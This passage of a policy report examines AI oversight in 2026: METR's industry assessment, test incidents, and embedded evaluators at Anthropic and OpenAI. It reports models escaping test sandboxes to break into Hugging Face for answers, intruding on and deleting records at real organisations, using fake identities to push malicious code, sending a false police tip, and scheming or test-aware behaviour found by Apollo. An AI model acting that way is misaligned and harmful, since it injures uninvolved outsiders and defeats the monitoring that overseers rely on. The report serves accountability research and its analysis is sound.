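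The four developers will find it harder to withdraw silently from the next assessment, because their names are now public and people would notice if one were missing from the report. But people still wouldn't know whether the company had withdrawn after seeing its results or had declined to join. Secure AI Now wants Congress to solve this problem by making participation compulsory.

### Whether METR has repeated the assessment

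METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but by 20 November it had not listed a second report covering several companies. On that date, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and one from August to October that seems to be the assessment of Anthropic alone. A new round may have begun privately, and METR's confidentiality rules would keep outsiders from knowing.

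METR may also be moving towards separate work with each developer. The same page invites developers to work with METR on alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Separate assessments can go deeper, and they make it harder for a weak company to hide in a group. But they come out at different times and on different terms, so they wouldn't give readers the view of the whole industry that METR set out to provide in 2025.

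METR's judgment that agents couldn't sustain a large rogue deployment describes the agents of February and March. In May, METR wrote that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust "in the coming months". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that public models are improving quickly at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. No comparable assessment of all four companies shows whether METR's judgment still holds.

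## The 2026 incidents and who detected and reported them

In the summer after METR's pilot, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that models they were testing had acted against real outsiders, in one case as early as January. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. None of the people or organisations affected had agreed to take part.

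### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, so pre-deployment testing would not have covered it.

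Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It stopped the activity on its own systems and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in the next day, and by 21 July it had told Hugging Face and the public.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff opened an incident, fixed the immediate problem and let the tests resume. Those leading the response didn't know how significant the agents' communications were. The early failure was therefore mainly in getting a warning to someone who could act on it, rather than in detection.

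The AI monitor that OpenAI uses on its staff's coding agents did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for.

OpenAI does not name any outside evaluator who monitored the tests as they ran. Afterwards, it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

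OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

### The intrusions Anthropic found in its own records

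Claude models taking hacking tests gained access to the real systems of three organisations because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest intrusions to April. The company discovered them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. It began the search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found all three cases by 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

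Irregular, an outside tester, was involved throughout and had built the test environment, but neither it nor Anthropic knew about the open connection. Irregular added little oversight because its job was to test the models, not to check Anthropic's controls.

Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In August, before METR had examined anything, the company was gathering records for METR's investigation when it came across some that its own search had missed, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September, after a search of roughly 481 million records had found no other case as severe.

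Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. It also disclosed that one model had deleted records at the organisation it attacked, whereas in July it had mentioned only stolen credentials and access to a database.

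Anthropic paused third-party hacking tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers must now keep the environment offline by default, confirm before starting that it is sealed and that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run live. The company had spent months strengthening its security, but conceded that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

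### The UK institute's test

During a hacking test in late July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

The institute's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. UK AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. By then the institute had told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted.

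The institute had run the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

In this incident, the outside party, UK AISI, was running the test. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it normally did. UK AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider this practice as models improved. It detected the incident through general security monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself.

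Mythos 5's actions in the institute's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its incident and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. When a developer halts its own tests for safety reasons, it should warn everyone else who is testing its models that same day, before it has worked out what to publish.

The institute now requires a justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring. It has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model often attacked in simulated versions of the test, even where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators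 to take misconduct seriously even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

### The false police tip

Claude models also took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. It was practising everyday tasks, not hacking, on randomly chosen web pages.

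Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The police were probably the only outsiders who could have noticed the tip, but their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

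Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with cases at other organisations. The company briefed the White House on the cases involving US government agencies and notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than the intrusions, so the tip doesn't contradict its September finding that no other case was as bad. But the police department presumably cares more about false evidence in a murder case than about whether a hacking incident was worse. A developer's threshold for severity partly determines what the public hears.

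Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This goes further than the August measures, which concentrated on hacking tests and other high-risk work. The company is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

### Where the time went

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When those affected heard | When the public heard | Time from event to disclosure |
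|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | From 11 July, with warning signs in late May | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face found it; OpenAI made contact by 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
| Three intrusions in Anthropic's tests | Earliest in April | Anthropic, by 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
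| Fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September | More than seven months |
| UK institute's test | 25 to 28 July | The institute, 28 July | GitHub, before 4 August | 4 August | 10 days from the first action |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, by 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | 83 days |

OpenAI published two days after its security alert, Anthropic six days after finding the first three intrusions, and the institute a week after its alarm. The longest delays came before anyone noticed the incidents. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would therefore have done little to speed up reporting of the April intrusions, and better monitoring of tests would have done more.

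### When the test causes the harm

Testing a model without its usual safeguards is especially risky when the problems are very hard, because a model that persists with an impossible problem may start looking for answers in places it isn't authorised to access. The test behind the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were among those 198. Some of the institute's runs also had faulty instructions that led the model to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task.

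More outside testing would therefore not automatically make the public safer. Outside testers need control protocols as strict as those they would expect of a developer. But the institute detected its incident sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic detected theirs, so its failure is not a good argument for leaving tests to the companies.

Stricter containment also has a drawback, since a test in a sealed environment may underestimate what a model could do outside it. The institute allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. After the institute's report, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely. For now, live monitoring seems a better compromise than relying on either an open connection or unverified containment.

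### How well voluntary disclosure worked

Voluntary disclosure arguably worked. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records within two days, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same. Both companies published unflattering details, and Anthropic corrected its own account. Reported harm was fairly small. OpenAI's models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, and Anthropic described the effects of the website actions as minimal.

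However, most of these assessments come from the organisations responsible. The intrusions Anthropic found were not harmless, since its models took data from companies unconnected to the tests. UK AISI also acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The bigger weakness is that the public hears only about incidents that a company has looked for, found and decided to report. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the April intrusions might never have become known, because neither the contractor nor the two victims it reached had noticed them. Hugging Face did notice, but it was OpenAI that told the public whose models were responsible.

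### The demands for independent verification

Pressure on OpenAI to disclose more began before August. The company had released only brief updates when Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, and Fortune (2026) described security researchers and executives pressing OpenAI for a full account. The institute's report on 4 August added to the concern. The Record wrote that the incidents had rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment.

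In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, published on 8 August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) gave the companies credit for disclosing but argued that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system." They want licensed outside organisations to verify whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would provide. They compare these organisations to financial auditors and expect insurers to use the findings to price AI risk. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that advocates this kind of verification.

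Freedman and Hadfield also claim that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had stayed silent. That seems right for Anthropic's case, but it is too strong for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already found the break-in. Whether licensed verifiers would have done better depends on what they were allowed to see. Irregular had access to Anthropic's models and still missed the open connection. A verifier entitled to ask what each company's monitoring left out could have learned before July that OpenAI's monitor did not cover its hacking tests and that Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact.

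## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff standing access to its internal tools and systems. METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year, and the limits of those reviews help explain what the new access was meant to add.

### Reviews of the risk reports

In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

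METR's next review, in March 2026, covered the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the unredacted report and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026). Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR's May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests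 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked an important possibility: AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could take over the work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes.

### Amodei's pledge

A reviewer of a risk report starts from what the developer chose to write down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded this in an essay of 12 September 2026. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

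*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly proposed that developers slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason for Amodei's change of mind was that AI had, by Amodei's account, been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. The other was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

An agreement to slow down is of little use if nobody can check compliance, so Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI has since begun its own pilot.

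Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Fortune's headline described the access as permanent (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), but Amodei promised only that it would be ongoing. Nothing in the pledge prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement, though doing so would damage its reputation, particularly after such a public promise.

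### The terms for Accenture and METR

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which it considered enough for ambitious projects.

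On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access as well. Six METR staff received company computers and a place to work. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). That comparison is more useful than calling the access "employee-like", since sales employees, for example, presumably can't open the records of a training run.

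Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the company can require redactions of some sensitive material. METR can therefore publish its verdict, but Anthropic can remove the confidential facts that led to it. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October, METR may tell readers when this has happened.

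| Term | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 18 September 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Comparable to an employee's |
| Questions to staff | Yes; about fifteen interviews for its November assessment | Yes |
| Publication | METR publishes its own conclusions, without a veto | Not settled when announced |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information, and METR may disclose that it did | Not settled when announced |
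| Payment | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic pays |

The METR announcement also fits Anthropic's pledge in the White House Accord, which commits companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

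### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR published its first major result on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. They wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In May, METR had accused the company of overlooking the possibility of such a speedup.

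The answer matters for control because judgments about what models can do to a company's controls go out of date sooner if models improve faster. Anthropic's safety framework also ties new safeguards, including the central logs of its development work, to a threshold that depends partly on the rate of progress.

METR studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed Anthropic's staff. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then.

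The 95 per cent confidence interval for this figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It understates the uncertainty because it assumes that METR analysed the data correctly. When METR tried other reasonable methods, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Most staff on the team, but not all, shared this view, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

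In one check, METR included models from all developers and got a noticeably lower result, 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case Anthropic's own scores are presumably the better guide.

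METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and the causes simply add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else for about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The 80 per cent estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure because benchmark scores can show that progress sped up but not why.

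AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore seems to come mainly from people working faster with AI, and people are still in a position to notice when something goes wrong.

The estimate also covers less than the headlines suggested. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's figure concerns well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on them tracks broader real-world ability. Anthropic's models are also nearing the top score on many of these benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

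### What Anthropic removed

METR disclosed at the top of its assessment that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

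Anthropic has a better reason for these redactions than commercial secrecy. If AI has roughly doubled one company's rate of progress, explaining how would help other companies do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. But the same facts are commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep them secret anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish and how much was only useful to competitors.

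The loss is serious because the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have settled on 1.3 or on 3. In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thought METR had come fairly close to this standard when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In November METR fell well short of it, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

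Without the evidence, readers also can't tell whether METR was too friendly, and METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Politicians, like the public, have been unable to get the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic about METR's findings. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later and refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

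The full report would be very useful to competitors, so a parliamentary committee may be the wrong place for it. Anthropic could instead show it to a body that already handles its secrets, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and let that body publish a judgment on whether the evidence supports METR's estimate, which would not reveal anything to competitors.

White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is weak confirmation because a company selling shares may not mind investors reading that its products improve twice as fast as before, even though the finding is alarming for safety.

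Anthropic also narrowed the project midway by dropping a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. This check was probably the closest of everything METR planned to what Amodei had promised, since it would have compared the company's conduct with its stated priorities. METR was at least free to tell readers that Anthropic had dropped it. Under the rules of METR's spring pilot with four developers, a company could have left without any public record.

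### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

On the same day, METR published a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed that section of the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about an early-warning threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then.

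The threshold depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

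Anthropic's public statement was true of that indicator, by a margin of 0.03. No one can measure the pace of research that precisely, so "not yet" gave readers more reassurance than the evidence justified. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who had read both versions could have made this criticism, which makes it the best example so far of what inside access adds. Anthropic seems to deserve some credit, because this embarrassing passage was published even though the company had the right to redact non-public information.

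Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

So Anthropic did not concede that METR had been right about July. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but the company's stated reason doesn't depend on it. Acting on an expectation is also more cautious, since the safeguards take effect before the models arrive. But it leaves open whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. If it had, it will have used such models for five and a half months by 1 January 2027, the date it set for its central logs.

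METR's record at Anthropic is better than critics of voluntary oversight might have expected. Twice in 2026 it publicly criticized the company's reasoning about automated research. But both times it agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use, and Anthropic would not have to act on such a finding.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

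METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models in the November assessment, mostly to analyse data. Gyges is more worried about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, many of METR's staff might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

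In the November assessment, for example, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is a reasonable way to handle a single case, but such cases will recur as long as few people have the necessary skills and the companies want to hire them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff to check a company like Anthropic, though METR's new funding may help.

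Accenture can supply more people, but it has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture sells its clients help with adopting AI, so if its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt a business that Accenture has built around the model.

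In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it passes this test, because it is a very large firm with many other clients and losing Anthropic's business would not ruin it. It has a similar partnership with OpenAI, under which it planned to train hundreds of thousands of workers on ChatGPT Enterprise (BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025)). But Accenture would fail the stricter test in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which rules out any other significant business with the developer. The OpenAI partnership also does little to make Accenture more independent, because it gives the firm a stake in the success of a second company whose models it might one day evaluate.

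Anthropic agrees that the funding is unsatisfactory. It pays Accenture directly because no pooled or government fund exists yet, and says either would be better. It also argues that Accenture's experience with business customers is an advantage, because evaluators who know how companies use AI may notice dangers that researchers miss. That experience may well help in evaluating a safeguard in a customer's product, but it is less relevant to whether Anthropic's own agents have too many permissions.

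A pooled fund would only change who pays for the evaluations. Accenture would still sell services built on Claude, a conflict of interest that Anthropic's answer doesn't address. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by giving Accenture the work that draws on its business experience and leaving judgments about Anthropic's own conduct to evaluators who don't sell anything built on Claude.

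## Independent assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems too. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four can see things that outsiders normally can't, but none of the published terms come close to an employee's access.

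OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, and suspects it is retreating from a much stronger promise.

### What the four assessors will do

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

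| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about faults that arise in training? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |
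| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |

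In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Reward hacking means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks there from early December and has agreed with OpenAI to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test OpenAI's monitors, after a similar exercise this year.

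Goodfire studies the internals of models, mainly to give OpenAI's researchers findings they will use to make models safer. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The work may do more for safety than a critical report would, but it isn't primarily a check on OpenAI. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, though OpenAI could make another offer.

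The financial terms vary too. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. METR doesn't take payment from OpenAI either, but Apollo and Goodfire may, since OpenAI usually offers it.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to do this before showing outsiders its unreleased models, but OpenAI could use confidentiality as a pretext for rejecting someone who has criticised it.

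### Apollo's case for working inside the company

Apollo Research has tested most of OpenAI's recent models shortly before their release, and it now thinks such tests come too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. First, a misaligned model could do harm during internal deployment, before outsiders test it. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. These two reasons also led METR to assess whole companies in the spring. Third, models increasingly recognise tests, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical.

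The Hugging Face break-in supports the first reason, because it happened while OpenAI was still developing the models involved. Apollo's results illustrate the third. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of test runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra wrote in 41 to 51 per cent of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with it. Apollo concluded that the low rate wasn't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In October, Apollo had a similar problem with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which at one point wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

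Evaluators inside the company could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday work for staff, where there are fewer signs of a test. They could also look at which behaviours its training rewarded. Both would give them evidence that a three-day test can't, though the model could still behave differently when it detects a test.

Apollo has a stake in this argument because it has spent months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument doesn't depend on Apollo's word, since METR had made much of the same argument months earlier.

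### Verifying or falsifying a claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with access to a company's systems start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Otherwise, an evaluator could spend four months reading interesting documents without reaching a conclusion. The paper borrows much of this approach from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

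Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
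3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. If the model reasoned about it, the developer would detect that reasoning.

OpenAI adopted nearly the same four claims for Apollo's pilot. This makes the pilot more independent, because an outside organisation in effect wrote the questions. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three.

The third claim depends on the developer monitoring all internal use, because it can't know that something never happened in sessions it didn't watch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the agreements, nearly claims this when it describes closely monitoring behaviour in internal deployment. But close monitoring doesn't necessarily cover all use, so an evaluator would first have to get the company to state exactly what it means. The company would need to specify whether internal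 use includes safety tests, contractors' work and experiments on a research team's own machines, and whether a session counts as monitored if the monitor reads only a sample of it or reads it a week later.

Once the claim is exact, evaluators can check it by comparing records that different teams keep. Suppose the company's servers recorded 10 million internal sessions in a month, and the monitor received 9.8 million. The missing 200,000 would refute the claim unless the company could show they were something else, such as misfiled customer traffic.

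If the totals matched, the evaluators could pick sessions at random and check that the monitor had read each one. If they checked 300 and found no gaps, they could be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of all sessions had gone unmonitored. This is because, if 1 per cent had, the chance of picking 300 monitored sessions in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. But 1 per cent of 10 million sessions is still 100,000, so the sample would support the claim that nearly all internal use is monitored, but not the claim that all of it is.

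Refuting the claim takes much less work, because one gap is enough. OpenAI's monitor didn't cover certain hacking tests before the Hugging Face break-in, and that gap would have refuted the broad version of the claim.

The hardest gaps to find are sessions that appear in neither record, perhaps because a team runs a model on equipment that nobody added to the list. Comparing records can't reveal these sessions, but an engineer on that team would know about them, so evaluators need to talk to staff as well as read logs. Even if the claim passed all these checks, that would show only that a monitor was running. Apollo's fourth claim covers whether the monitor would detect anything.

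### What OpenAI may withhold

OpenAI's earlier contracts let outsiders publish research only with its written approval. METR still worked under similar terms in June 2026, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. In its post about the results, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it wrote.

The terms for Apollo and Transluce are better. Transluce has editorial control over its report. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can still keep several kinds of information from the public.

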